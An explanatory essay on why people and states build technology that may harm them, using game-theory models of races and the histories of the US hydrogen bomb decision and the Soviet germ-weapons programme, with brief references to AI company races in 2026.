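# Why people and institutions build technology that may harm them, and whether voluntary restraint works

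## How people can come to build what harms them

People have often built dangerous technology after clear warnings, and some of the clearest warnings came from the builders themselves. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement that AI development might outrun anyone's ability to control it, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), and they went on working. Such conduct is sometimes irrational, but people, companies and governments can come to build something harmful in several different ways, most of which don't require anyone to be foolish or wicked. What would stop them depends on which of these ways led them to build it.

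### Whose interests

A technology undermines people's interests if it leaves them worse off than if nobody had built it, judged by what they care about and with knowledge of the facts. Even a machine that has not yet harmed anyone undermines people's interests if it exposes them to a danger they would refuse if they understood it. Builders in a contest usually make a different comparison, with a world in which a rival built the technology first, so a bomb can be a gain by their standard even if it leaves them worse off than if nobody had built it.

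The interests of a builder, an institution and humanity also differ. An engineer at an AI company gets a salary, a reputation and interesting problems to work on, and the company gets revenue and a position in its market. Humanity has an interest in the technology's benefits and in surviving. The engineer has only one of about eight billion shares in that interest but receives the whole salary.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Katzke and Futerman, gives a numerical example about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Suppose the United States is about to build such a system and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it estimates a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese dominance at least as bad as losing control. A government that cares above all about national survival will build, because 10% is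 less than 20%. But if Chinese engineers would also have a 10% chance of losing control, holding back leaves humanity with only a 2% risk of a loss of control. Building therefore halves the risk to the state but raises the risk to humanity fivefold, from 2% to 10%.

### Five routes

At least five routes lead to a harmful technology. They overlap, and a single project can follow several.

- The builders make an honest mistake about the risk. A family brings a charcoal grill indoors during a power cut, not knowing that it gives off carbon monoxide.
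- Someone else persuades or deceives them. A driver buys an unsafe car because the seller has wound back the mileage.
- The people who decide gain, and other people pay. A landlord fits cheap windows and the tenants pay for the heating.
- Each party to a contest fears being second. Two shops on one street both open on Sundays in case the other does, and end up with the same customers and a seven-day week.
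- The builders do not count the outcome as a harm. A motorcyclist takes off the silencer because he likes the noise.

Error and deception both involve false beliefs, but a landlord or a motorcyclist may have every fact right, and so may both shopkeepers. The shopkeepers' case is odd because they knowingly harm themselves, and it takes a little arithmetic to see how.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game

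The standard model of such a contest is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), it is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story, in which a prosecutor tempts two prisoners to confess against each other. Two firms can be in the same position if each can hold back or race to build a risky product, and neither can force the other to hold back.

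| Firm A | Firm B | A's payoff, no disaster | A's payoff, shared expected loss of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| races | holds back | 5 | 2 |
| holds back | holds back | 3 | 3 |
| races | races | 1 | −2 |
| holds back | races | 0 | −3 |

In the column without a disaster, if B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both firms race and get 1 each when they could have had 3, even though neither has misjudged anything. This is a collective-action problem, in which each party does best by acting one way, yet all are worse off when all act that way.

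Now suppose that if either firm races, there is a one-in-ten chance of a disaster in which both firms lose 30. This expected loss of 3 lowers both firms' payoffs whenever either one races. If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too (3 against 2). If B races, the danger exists whatever A does, and A still does better by racing (−2 against −3). The dilemma has become a coordination game, in which each firm's best move depends on what the other will do. The outcome is stable if both firms hold back or if both race. Writers on arms races call this version a stag hunt or a trust dilemma.

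With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. If the expected loss rises from 3 to 4, A should hold back if it thinks the chance that B will do so is better than one in three. Katzke and Futerman make the general point that the worse a race would be for both sides, the less confidence each needs in the other. They conclude that an agreement could hold even if verification, the means by which one party checks that another is complying, were far from perfect.

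Whether a firm should race depends on how the danger changes with the number of racers, as well as on how bad the disaster would be. If a second racer adds enough danger, for example by raising the expected loss from 3 to 5, then A should hold back whatever B does. If the disaster can happen only when both race, the game becomes Chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other and each wants the other to swerve. *Transforming Climate Dilemmas from Tragedy to Cooperation* (2021) describes the same changes in climate bargaining, where changing how the outcomes rank turns one game into another. Formal models of AI races show a similar pattern. Only racing lasts when the risk is low, only restraint lasts when it is high, and either can last in between. Examples are Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) and, for states, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues' *Are we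 Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026).

A good deal depends on which game the builders are in, and people disagree about that. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, described the position of the AI companies in 2026 as a classic prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think a race between states to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because even the winner might lose control of what it had built. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lays out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and then disputes it, partly because one side's racing makes the other side more likely to race. The main disagreement is over the top row of the table. Someone who thinks a lone racer would probably win safely will put a high number there, while someone who expects the winner to suffer the same disaster as everyone else will put a low one, and game theory can't settle which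 is right.

In climate bargaining experiments, players contribute their own money to keep the group from crossing a threshold beyond which everyone loses heavily. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), found that fear of crossing a known threshold made players almost certain to cooperate, even when they were unsure how bad the catastrophe would be. When they were unsure where the threshold lay, cooperation collapsed. A later review, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, adds that an uncertain threshold still produces more cooperation than no threshold at all. These are small games with small stakes, but builders of a new technology seldom know where the dangerous point is, so their situation is closer to that of the groups that failed to cooperate.

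Repeating the dilemma can encourage restraint. When Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play it a hundred times, the players did not defect in every round. The mathematician John Nash, commenting on a draft, pointed out that players in a long series of games can punish a betrayal in a later round. If each firm holds back until the other races, and then races forever, holding back is the better choice under the payoffs without a disaster as long as the chance of another round is above one half. This is more reassuring for shopkeepers than for firms in a technology race, where being first brings a large advantage and caution takes time. The firm that gets there first may not have to play again.

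### Costs that fall on others

A landlord can install cheap windows without any pressure from rivals, because the resulting costs fall on tenants. Costs or benefits that fall on people who had no part in a decision are called externalities, and large risks almost always create them. If a company with $1 billion in assets runs a 1% risk of doing $100 billion of damage, the expected damage is $1 billion. But the company cannot lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is $10 million, and a project that earns $20 million looks worthwhile to the company. Its managers could know all of this and go ahead. Benefits can also fall on others. A firm that publishes a new safety technique helps rivals who paid nothing for it, which is a reason to expect too little of that work.

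Externalities and contests often occur together. Two firms in a race harm each other, and they also put at risk many people who own no shares in either. An agreement that suits both firms may therefore still be bad for everyone else.

### The security dilemma

Two states can fall into an arms race that neither wants. *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) begins with the absence of any authority above states that can make and enforce law between them. The security dilemma is that the steps one state takes to make itself safer tend to make others less safe. One government builds missiles to deter an attack. Its neighbour cannot be sure of that intention, and the missiles could also be used to attack, so it builds more of its own. The first government takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Jervis compares the two to the hunters in a story of Rousseau's, who will all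 eat well if they stay together to trap a stag, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the rest go hungry.

Jervis argues that cooperation is more likely when being cheated does little harm, mutual hostility does a lot, and each side expects the other to cooperate. With superintelligence, being cheated would do a lot of harm, which makes cooperation less likely. Katzke and Futerman argue that an American project to build it, even one meant as protection, would threaten the nuclear deterrent on which China and Russia rely. Either country might then see reason to attack the data centres before the work was finished.

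### Goals that few members share

A company or state can pursue a goal that most of its members would reject. Voting rules alone can cause this. Suppose the three members of a company's board agree to build a risky system only if a rival is close behind and the risk is manageable. Ann believes both conditions hold. Ben thinks a rival is close but the risk is too great. Carla thinks the risk is manageable but sees no rival. Ben and Carla would therefore both vote against building. But if the board votes on each condition separately, both pass by two to one, and the company builds the system. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

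More ordinary pressures also lead people to build what may harm them. Objectors tend to resign, which leaves the decision to people who object less. Large projects divide the labour, so hardly anyone's own task is the dangerous one. Anyone with doubts can also use the replaceability argument, that refusing to build something changes little because someone else, perhaps less careful, will build it. If a hundred employees each reason this way, they all stay, even though the project might not have survived if they had all left together.

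### Persuaded or trapped

Accurate information about the danger would stop builders who had been mistaken or deceived, but not two firms in a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm already knows that both would be better off if both held back, but it would still be at a disadvantage if it held back alone.

The distinction is blurry, because news about the danger can change the game itself. If two firms that expected no shared loss come to expect one of 3, they move from one column of the table to the other. They may still both race, but each now has a reason to stop if the other will, and what each lacks is information about its rival's intentions rather than about the technology. People can also be falsely persuaded that they are in a trap, for example by an exaggerated report of a rival's progress.

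"We had no choice" is also a convenient belief for a builder. It is worth asking whether the rival really existed, and whether anyone tried to find out or to propose a joint halt.

### Voluntary restraint and binding rules

Voluntary restraint means holding back from building or releasing something when the law doesn't require it. It is unilateral when one party holds back regardless of what its rivals do. It can also be mutual, as in a moratorium, which is an agreed halt to a kind of work for a set time or until certain conditions are met. Even a signed moratorium is voluntary if no court or regulator can enforce it.

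In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm that holds back alone gets 0 instead of 1, and its rival races anyway. A public promise changes this a little, since breaking it does some damage to a firm's reputation, but Katzke and Futerman regard such statements as weak commitments and doubt that any realistic promise between states could hold where survival is at stake. A binding rule can make holding back the better choice whatever a firm expects its rival to do. If a regulator fines each firm 3 units for racing, in the column without a disaster, racing alone brings 2, less than the 3 for mutual restraint, and racing against a racer brings −2, less than the 0 for holding back. The shared disaster also took off 3, but from the careful firm as well as the reckless one, so the firms still had to trust each other.

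Rules have weaknesses too. They take time to write, someone has to detect breaches, and a national regulator cannot fine a foreign rival. Voluntary restraint can begin immediately, but the practical question is how far people can rely on it, and for how long.

### Choosing cases

History can help answer that, if used with care. The eight cases ahead run from the hydrogen bomb to the AI companies of 2026. They were chosen to cover all five routes and to include both people who held back and people who did not. They favour episodes in which the participants left some record of what they knew.

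A selection like that can mislead because disasters leave inquiries and archives, while a project that somebody quietly dropped may leave no record. Warnings that came true are also famous, while most others are not. If experts issued a hundred warnings and ten proved right, a historian who studied only those ten would conclude that people should always listen, and would not learn what people would have lost by listening to the other ninety. Eight cases can show that people have come to build harmful technology in a particular way, and how it happened, but not how common it is.

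## The decision to build the hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1952

A hydrogen bomb gets energy from fusing light atoms, while the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki split heavy ones. In 1949 American physicists thought such a weapon might be a thousand times as powerful as those two, but they did not know how to make it. That October the government's senior scientific advisers unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build it. Three years later the United States exploded the first one, and some of those advisers had helped. The people involved argued in writing, and enough of the documents are now public to show what each side believed and when.

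Physicists had discussed the hydrogen bomb since 1942, but at first nobody was in a hurry to build it. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) traces how often they changed their minds about it. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and the physicist Enrico Fermi both recommended the bomb in 1944 and turned against it after Hiroshima. By 1947 talks on international control of atomic weapons had failed, and both men supported a slow programme. Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born physicist and the bomb's most constant advocate, later counted three senior physicists who had worked on it between 1947 and 1949, for about eleven months in all. Even Teller put it last on his list of subjects for a meeting at Los Alamos in August 1949.

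### The Soviet test

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, and in September an American plane picked up the debris over the North Pacific. According to *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975), most American atomic scientists had guessed in 1945 that the Soviets would need four or five years. The Soviets took four years and six weeks, but most officials and members of Congress had forgotten the estimate or never heard it.

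On 5 October, Lewis Strauss called for an intensive effort on the hydrogen bomb. He was one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American weapons programme. Five days later, the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez told Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, that the Soviets might already be ahead. They reasoned that the Soviet Union had a leading expert on light elements, and that it had a reason to try something else because it would struggle to match American production of ordinary atomic bombs. This explained why the Soviets might want a hydrogen bomb but didn't show that they were building one.

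John Manley, the associate director of Los Alamos, admitted that the Americans knew almost nothing about Soviet work. He concluded that the laboratory should stop guessing at Soviet timetables and work as fast as its resources allowed. The Americans were only guessing that they had a rival, but they guessed correctly. According to York, both countries began high-priority programmes in late 1949 or early 1950.

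### The advisers' report

The commission put the question to the General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of nine outside scientists and engineers chaired by Oppenheimer. Eight of them met in Washington on 29 and 30 October. The ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe and had written that he deplored the prospect of such an effort but could not conclude that the country should hold back.

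The members did not object to nuclear weapons in general, and they began by recommending more production of bomb material and more atomic weapons for battlefield use. They also thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. Yet none of the eight endorsed a high-priority programme, and all agreed that an all-out commitment would be wrong "at the present moment". Their reasons, drawn from the report and its annexes, were as follows.

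1. The bomb's power has no built-in limit. Once it works at all, its makers can enlarge it cheaply, until a single bomb lays waste hundreds of square miles.
2. Nobody could confine such a weapon to military targets, so using it would mean killing civilians on an enormous scale.
3. The United States already has enough atomic bombs to answer any attack, including one with hydrogen bombs.
4. American work on the bomb would not deter the Soviets from building their own, while American restraint might set an example.
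5. The danger to humanity therefore outweighs any military gain.

In December, Lee DuBridge, a committee member and president of the California Institute of Technology, supplied calculations for the third step. The area that a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a thousand times the energy destroys only a hundred times the area. DuBridge estimated that thirty atomic bombs could do the same job against any realistic target, and that the materials for one hydrogen bomb would otherwise make eight atomic ones. With other costs included, the new weapon would be two or three times cheaper for the same destruction, which is a real saving but hardly enough to decide whether a country survives.

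The committee split over how far to bind the United States. Six members, among them Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote that the bomb "should never be produced" and wanted an unqualified, unilateral commitment not to build it. Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi condemned the bomb more harshly, as "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their proposal was more conditional. They wanted the president to declare it wrong to begin such a programme and to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build the weapon. They thought existing instruments would very probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge, so it could be partly verified without inspectors.

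Galison and Bernstein find a gap in Fermi and Rabi's argument. Fermi and Rabi thought the United States should hold back only as long as the Soviets did, which implies that it would need a hydrogen bomb once the Soviets had one. But they also wrote that atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation, and they never explained what a hydrogen bomb would add.

The haste of the meeting may account for some of this. On 21 October Oppenheimer had written to Conant that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, recorded in his diary that Fermi and Rabi favoured going ahead on the Saturday of the meeting, but by Sunday both had signed against it. Several participants later credited Conant with turning the others. But when the committee met again in early December, no member wanted to change his view.

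### The case for building

On 9 November the commission sent its own advice to President Truman in a memorandum, *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949). All five commissioners accepted the same technical premises, including that the bomb would probably work and would take at least three years. The Soviets could probably build one in about the same time, and the United States would be able to detect their first test. By 1956 the new bombs might add little to the area that American forces could destroy. A ship could carry a bomb too large for any aircraft, which might leave the United States more exposed than the Soviet Union. Perhaps ten explosions might pollute the atmosphere dangerously, though the commissioners were still waiting to learn whether this was so.

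They reached different conclusions from these shared facts. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth advised against developing the bomb at that time. Smyth pointed out that Truman could reverse a decision to wait more easily than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction, then develop the bomb if that failed and the Defense Department agreed. Dean wrote that renouncing the bomb publicly would hand the Soviets a potential monopoly.

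The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), the heads of the armed services, gave their view on 23 November. Two days later, Strauss's *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949) recommended development at the highest priority, subject to military and diplomatic advice. The Joint Chiefs, Strauss, Teller and McMahon together made an argument that also had five steps.

1. The bomb is probably feasible, and Soviet scientists are capable of building it.
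2. An American decision to hold back would not stop them. Teller had told Fermi as early as 1945 that if the thing was possible, nobody could prevent it, which is a version of the replaceability argument.
3. For the Soviets alone to have the bomb would be "intolerable", in the Joint Chiefs' word. Teller thought the American position would be hopeless.
4. The bomb is no worse morally than weapons already in use. McMahon asked what difference it made whether one hydrogen bomb or 143 atomic bombs scorched a thousand square miles.
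5. The United States must therefore build it, and soon.

Both sides of the American debate thought the bomb would probably work, and the majority of the General Advisory Committee acknowledged that the Soviets might build it whatever the Americans did. The two sides disagreed mainly about how dangerous it would be to come second. For the Joint Chiefs, holding back while the Soviets went ahead was the worst possible outcome, as it is for each player in a prisoner's dilemma. The committee's majority thought the country could accept that outcome because its atomic bombs would still deter an attack. If the majority was right, the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma and could hold back whatever the Soviets did.

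The armed services had done little analysis to support the claim that a Soviet monopoly on the hydrogen bomb would be "intolerable." General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the advisers in October that the weapon's chief value would be psychological. In mid-November Robert LeBaron, who chaired the Pentagon's liaison committee with the commission, conceded that military analysts had not thought deeply about how they might use it. A psychological advantage can still matter. The chemist Harold Urey warned that if the Soviets alone had the bomb they would probably demand surrender, and a frightened government might give in even if it had many atomic bombs.

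A written exchange between Strauss and Smyth, which Galison and Bernstein found among Strauss's papers, shows how the two sides talked past each other. Strauss asked whether the Soviets could build the bomb and whether they might try, and Smyth answered yes to both. When Strauss asked whether the United States could then risk not having it, Smyth wrote that he did not know, and asked whether the country could risk an international situation for which it was partly responsible. Smyth was pointing to the security dilemma, but Strauss labelled the page "oversimplification".

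### Truman's decision

Truman referred the decision to Lilienthal, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson, who favoured the bomb, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson, whose vote would decide. Acheson listened to Oppenheimer but could not see how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm by example. The three men met only twice. On 31 January 1950 they recommended going ahead at least as far as a test, though Lilienthal agreed reluctantly. Truman approved the recommendation in a seven-minute meeting.

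Truman announced in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman Library, 1950) that he had directed the commission to "continue" its work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until the world had a satisfactory plan for international control. A poll taken around the time of the announcement found 73% in favour of building the bomb and 18% against, although about half of those asked would have preferred to try for an agreement with the Soviets first. Before Truman decided, no American official had offered Moscow the pledge that Fermi and Rabi wanted or made the secret approach that Dean and Strauss wanted.

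On its face, Truman's order committed the country only to finding out whether the bomb was possible. *NSC 68*, a National Security Council strategic review that he ordered the same day, quotes his advisers' question about whether a programme to establish feasibility would prejudge the larger decisions. Such a programme was almost bound to do so, because the General Advisory Committee had explained in October that nobody could know whether a design worked without building and detonating it.

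The day after the announcement, Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer doubted that Fuchs could have passed on much of value about a bomb that nobody yet knew how to make. But the news added to the alarm, and on 10 March Truman secretly ordered preparations to produce the weapon, although nobody knew whether it would work.

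### "Technically sweet"

The hydrogen bomb design that Teller had proposed did not work. In 1950, calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam indicated that the reaction would die out. By November, the commission's new chairman, Dean, was telling Congress that one hydrogen bomb might cost as much as 100 or 150 ordinary atomic bombs. Teller asked for more people to do calculations but had no new idea.

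Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found a different design, which removed most of the technical obstacles and made the bomb comparatively cheap. Oppenheimer hosted a meeting at Princeton that June to review the programme, and Teller later recalled that Oppenheimer warmly supported the new design. Most of the scientists' remaining opposition faded. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had told Los Alamos in February 1950 that developing the weapon was morally wrong, joined the work.

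Oppenheimer gave his best-known account of such changes of mind in 1954, before a board that was deciding whether he was a security risk. The board was examining him partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. He testified that when people see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded. He said the atomic bomb had come about the same way.

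Many of Oppenheimer's colleagues had also been drawn to weapons work by its scientific interest. Norris Bradbury, who succeeded him at Los Alamos, told the staff in October 1945 that another test explosion might even be fun. Ulam wrote in his memoirs that he had seen nothing immoral in trying to calculate physical phenomena, and that the bomb's strategic value was a separate matter. Scientific interest sustained the idea of a hydrogen bomb through years when no one else was asking for it. Galison and Bernstein conclude that scientists were the first to push for the bomb, and that neither industry nor the armed forces had lobbied hard for it before Truman decided.

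The elegance of the later design cannot explain Truman's order. He gave it in January 1950, more than a year before that design existed, when the only available design was clumsy and probably useless. Neither he nor Acheson was a physicist. The later design also cannot fully explain why the scientists changed their minds, because they began to do so before it existed. Fermi was working on the problem in 1950, and after the Korean War broke out that June, Bethe reluctantly agreed to consult, still hoping that the bomb would prove impossible.

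The new design also changed the practical case for the bomb. If Americans could build it, so could the Soviets, and Bethe had always said he would help if the Soviets might get it first. The design met the objection about cost too. When Oppenheimer testified, he was defending himself against suspicions that he had obstructed the project, so it suited him to describe his change of mind as something any scientist would have done. His remark is good evidence that physicists knew the temptation, but much weaker evidence of how it compared with war and fear of the Soviets.

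Many opponents of the hydrogen bomb had relied on doubts about whether it would work and what it would cost, and when those doubts went away, so did most of the opposition. The moral objections were still as strong, and the prospect of success made them more urgent. In June 1951 the bomb was as unlimited in its power, and as unsuited to military targets, as it had been in October 1949.

In 1952 a State Department panel that included Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American wartime research, again argued for restraint. It proposed postponing the first full-scale test and seeking a ban on all such tests. A ban would have been fairly easy to check, since neither country could develop the weapon without exploding one. The panel found no support in Washington. Truman wanted to delay the test by a few days to keep it out of the presidential election, but he dropped the idea when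 officials told him that even a delay that short would be too wasteful.

### Could the United States have waited?

The American and Soviet tests that followed give some idea of how much time the United States had to spare. A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is that of a million tons. The yields are York's 1975 figures.

| Date | Country | Yield | Kind of device |
|---|---|---|---|
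| 1 November 1952 | United States ("Mike") | 10 megatons | First true hydrogen explosion, from a device the size of a house |
| November 1952 | United States ("King") | 500 kilotons | Very large ordinary atomic bomb |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union ("Joe 4") | a few hundred kilotons | Partly a fusion weapon, without the unlimited power |
| 1 March 1954 | United States ("Bravo") | 15 megatons | First true hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry |
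| November 1955 | Soviet Union | a few megatons | First Soviet bomb of the same type |

The Soviets were three years behind the first American hydrogen explosion and twenty months behind the first American test of a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could deliver. Their 1953 device was probably less powerful than an ordinary atomic bomb that the Americans had tested nine months earlier.

York, who had been the first director of Livermore, the country's second weapons laboratory, used these dates to ask what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He assumed the Soviets would have ignored American restraint. They would have exploded their partial fusion device in August 1953, American instruments would have detected it, and the United States would have begun a crash programme with better computers and more experimental results than it had in 1950. York estimated that the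 United States would have had a hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956. In his worst plausible case, the Soviets still tested theirs in November 1955, so the two countries would have had the bomb at about the same time. A gap of a few months either way would have mattered little, because turning a prototype into an arsenal takes years and the United States had more factories to do it.

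York thought a longer Soviet delay was more likely. Soviet scientists had learned from the American test of 1952 that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have held clues. Without the test, he guessed, they would have needed until 1957 or 1958. He also saw a chance, though well below even, that the delay would have left the question to Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in limiting arms than Truman and Stalin had been.

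York knew how the Soviet programme had turned out. In 1949 the commissioners thought the Soviets could probably match the American pace, and even York's worst case does not include the Soviets finding the good design early and on their own. How likely that was depends on how hard the idea was to find, and Bethe and Teller disagreed about this. Bethe wrote in 1952 that it had come from a series of accidents, and that the calculations of 1950 would have led nearly any other scientist to give up. Teller presented it as a natural outgrowth of earlier work. Each had a stake in the answer, since Bethe was defending the pace of work at Los Alamos and Teller was complaining about it. The Soviet success in 1955 does not settle the matter, because Soviet scientists had by then known for three years that it could be done.

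Andrei Sakharov, who played a leading part in designing the Soviet bombs, wrote in his memoirs that nothing would have dissuaded Stalin and his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, from going ahead, and that they would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. Sakharov knew the programme from inside, though he was not among the men who made the decisions. If he was right, the committee's hope of setting an example was mistaken.

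York's argument still holds, because he already assumed that the Soviets would not have held back. Sakharov can be right that the Soviets would have built the bomb anyway, and York can still be right that the United States could have waited without much danger. It is less certain what the United States would have gained by waiting. Stalin died in March 1953 and Beria fell from power that summer, so Sakharov's judgement of them is weak evidence about their successors, on whom York's best case depends.

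Events in 1954 provide some evidence about the American half of that best case. That spring, protests over the fallout from Bravo led Eisenhower to consider a moratorium on testing. Strauss, by then the commission's chairman, opposed it, as did the defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs. Eisenhower reluctantly gave way on 23 June.

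## The Soviet germ-weapons programme and American disinformation

Truman had refused to renounce the hydrogen bomb unilaterally, but almost twenty years later, on 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would unilaterally end its offensive biological weapons programme, which had worked on ways to attack people, livestock and crops with disease. The United States destroyed its stocks and converted its laboratories. After the announcement, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that the American programme was continuing in secret. About two years after the announcement, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its own programme.

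Few historical cases come closer to one country persuading another to build something dangerous to both, but historians disagree about whether the false American reports affected the Soviet programme.

### A ban without inspectors

Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971. American and Soviet negotiators then settled the final text. According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, they removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspection. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer such weapons. Governments signed it on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction, but it gave its members no means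 of checking on one another.

The Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme since 1928, but when it ratified the convention it declared that it had no such weapons. The Communist Party's Central Committee had approved the programme's expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before Soviet diplomats signed the convention. The expanded programme aimed to use genetic engineering, which was then just emerging, to make diseases more useful as weapons. It came to include 40 to 50 sites, many of them under Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business. At its peak the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

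Nobody outside the Soviet military has learned what the weapons were for. The Soviet aircraft that would have carried them could not reach the American mainland, apart from Alaska, so Leitenberg infers that the targets were in Europe and China.

### Messages from double agents

The American deception began with nerve gas. For 21 years from 1959, Joseph Cassidy, an army sergeant working for the FBI, pretended to sell secrets to Soviet intelligence. He passed on a mixture of real and false data to sidetrack Soviet work on chemical weapons, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *Cassidy's Run*, a book by the journalist David Wise. Kirkus Reviews reports that a secret Pentagon committee vetted what he handed over. Such a trick works only if the rival believes the Americans are making progress, and that belief also gives the rival a reason to work harder.

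From 1965 the FBI and the army ran a similar effort on biological weapons. Leitenberg's slides for the University of Maryland (2013) name Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer secretly working for the United States, as one of the channels. At first the aim was to mislead Moscow about which diseases American scientists were studying. After Nixon's announcement, the operation also spread the claim that the United States still had a covert offensive programme.

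Hardly anyone else in the American government knew about the deception. In 1971 the FBI mentioned it at a briefing for State Department officials, and someone there alerted the National Security Council. The deception stopped by the middle of that year. Leitenberg could not find out whether the Americans sent Moscow a correction or said nothing more.

### Did Moscow act on the reports?

Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former CIA analyst, argued in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that the deception had backfired by encouraging the Soviet expansion. He pointed to a top-secret Soviet decree of August 1967, which reviewed the evidence of an extensive American chemical and biological programme and called for matching preparations. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, quotes Garthoff's admission that he never obtained the decree and had found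 only a reference to it in an index of closed files.

| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Begins sending false reports about its biological work | Runs a modest programme |
| August 1967 | Still has a large offensive programme | Issues the secret decree on matching it |
| November 1969 | Renounces biological weapons, then sends reports that it has not | Continues its programme |
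| Mid-1971 | Stops the deception | |
| End of 1971 | | Approves the expansion |
| April 1972 | Signs the convention | Signs the convention |

The dates are consistent with Garthoff's argument but do not prove it. The 1967 decree is weaker evidence than it looks, because the United States had an extensive programme at the time. Soviet leaders could have learned of it from accurate intelligence or from the large amount that the Americans published. The lie that could have mattered most was that the United States had a covert programme after 1969, but no available Soviet document shows that anyone relied on it.

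Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the fullest history of the Soviet programme (2012), have described the effect of the deception in different ways. In the book they called it "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief in American cheating, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. A stronger passage, quoted in the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), suggests that the deception may have led to the massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. But in 2014 Leitenberg told Congress that, in his judgement, the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Zilinskas listed six causes of the expansion in 2016 and did not include the deception. These statements can all be true if the false reports enlarged one branch of a programme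 that would have existed anyway.

Leitenberg bases his conclusion mainly on the absence of evidence. The Central Committee papers he obtained never mention the American reports, and none of the people he interviewed had heard of the operation. But those papers date from 1986 to 1992, at least fourteen years after the decision, and the papers from 1971 remain secret. The scientists he interviewed lacked the clearance to know how the military leadership had reached its decision. Besides, people fooled by the operation would not have known about the deception, because they would have heard only that a good source confirmed what they already suspected.

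There is good evidence that the Americans sent false reports and that the Soviets expanded their programme, but the claim that the reports caused the expansion is inferred from timing. The case for other causes is stronger, though it too relies heavily on what former insiders remembered or had heard from colleagues.

### Reasons that did not depend on the deception

Zilinskas gives the leading role to two men, a biochemist and a general. The biochemist, Yuri Ovchinnikov, was one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest political body. Soviet biology was far behind the West's, largely because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whose false theories displaced genetics for a generation. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He reportedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon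 and you'll get full support". The remark may be apocryphal, but several former weapons scientists said he had little interest in the weapons themselves.

In 1970 or early 1971 Ovchinnikov reportedly sent the Central Committee a memorandum arguing that national defence required biological weapons based on the new genetics. The techniques of the new genetics were among those that led Western biologists to halt some of their experiments in 1974. Nobody outside the Soviet system has published the memorandum. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the Biopreparat institutes, knew of its contents only from friends.

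The general, Yefim Smirnov, had directed the military's biological programme since the 1950s. By the late 1960s, some officers thought it had achieved little and that a country with nuclear weapons didn't need it, and the military command had considered closing it. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably told the doubters that the Americans had merely moved their weapons work to universities and private companies. Soviet military intelligence would have been willing to support him, because it often exaggerated American strength in ways that helped the armed forces obtain money.

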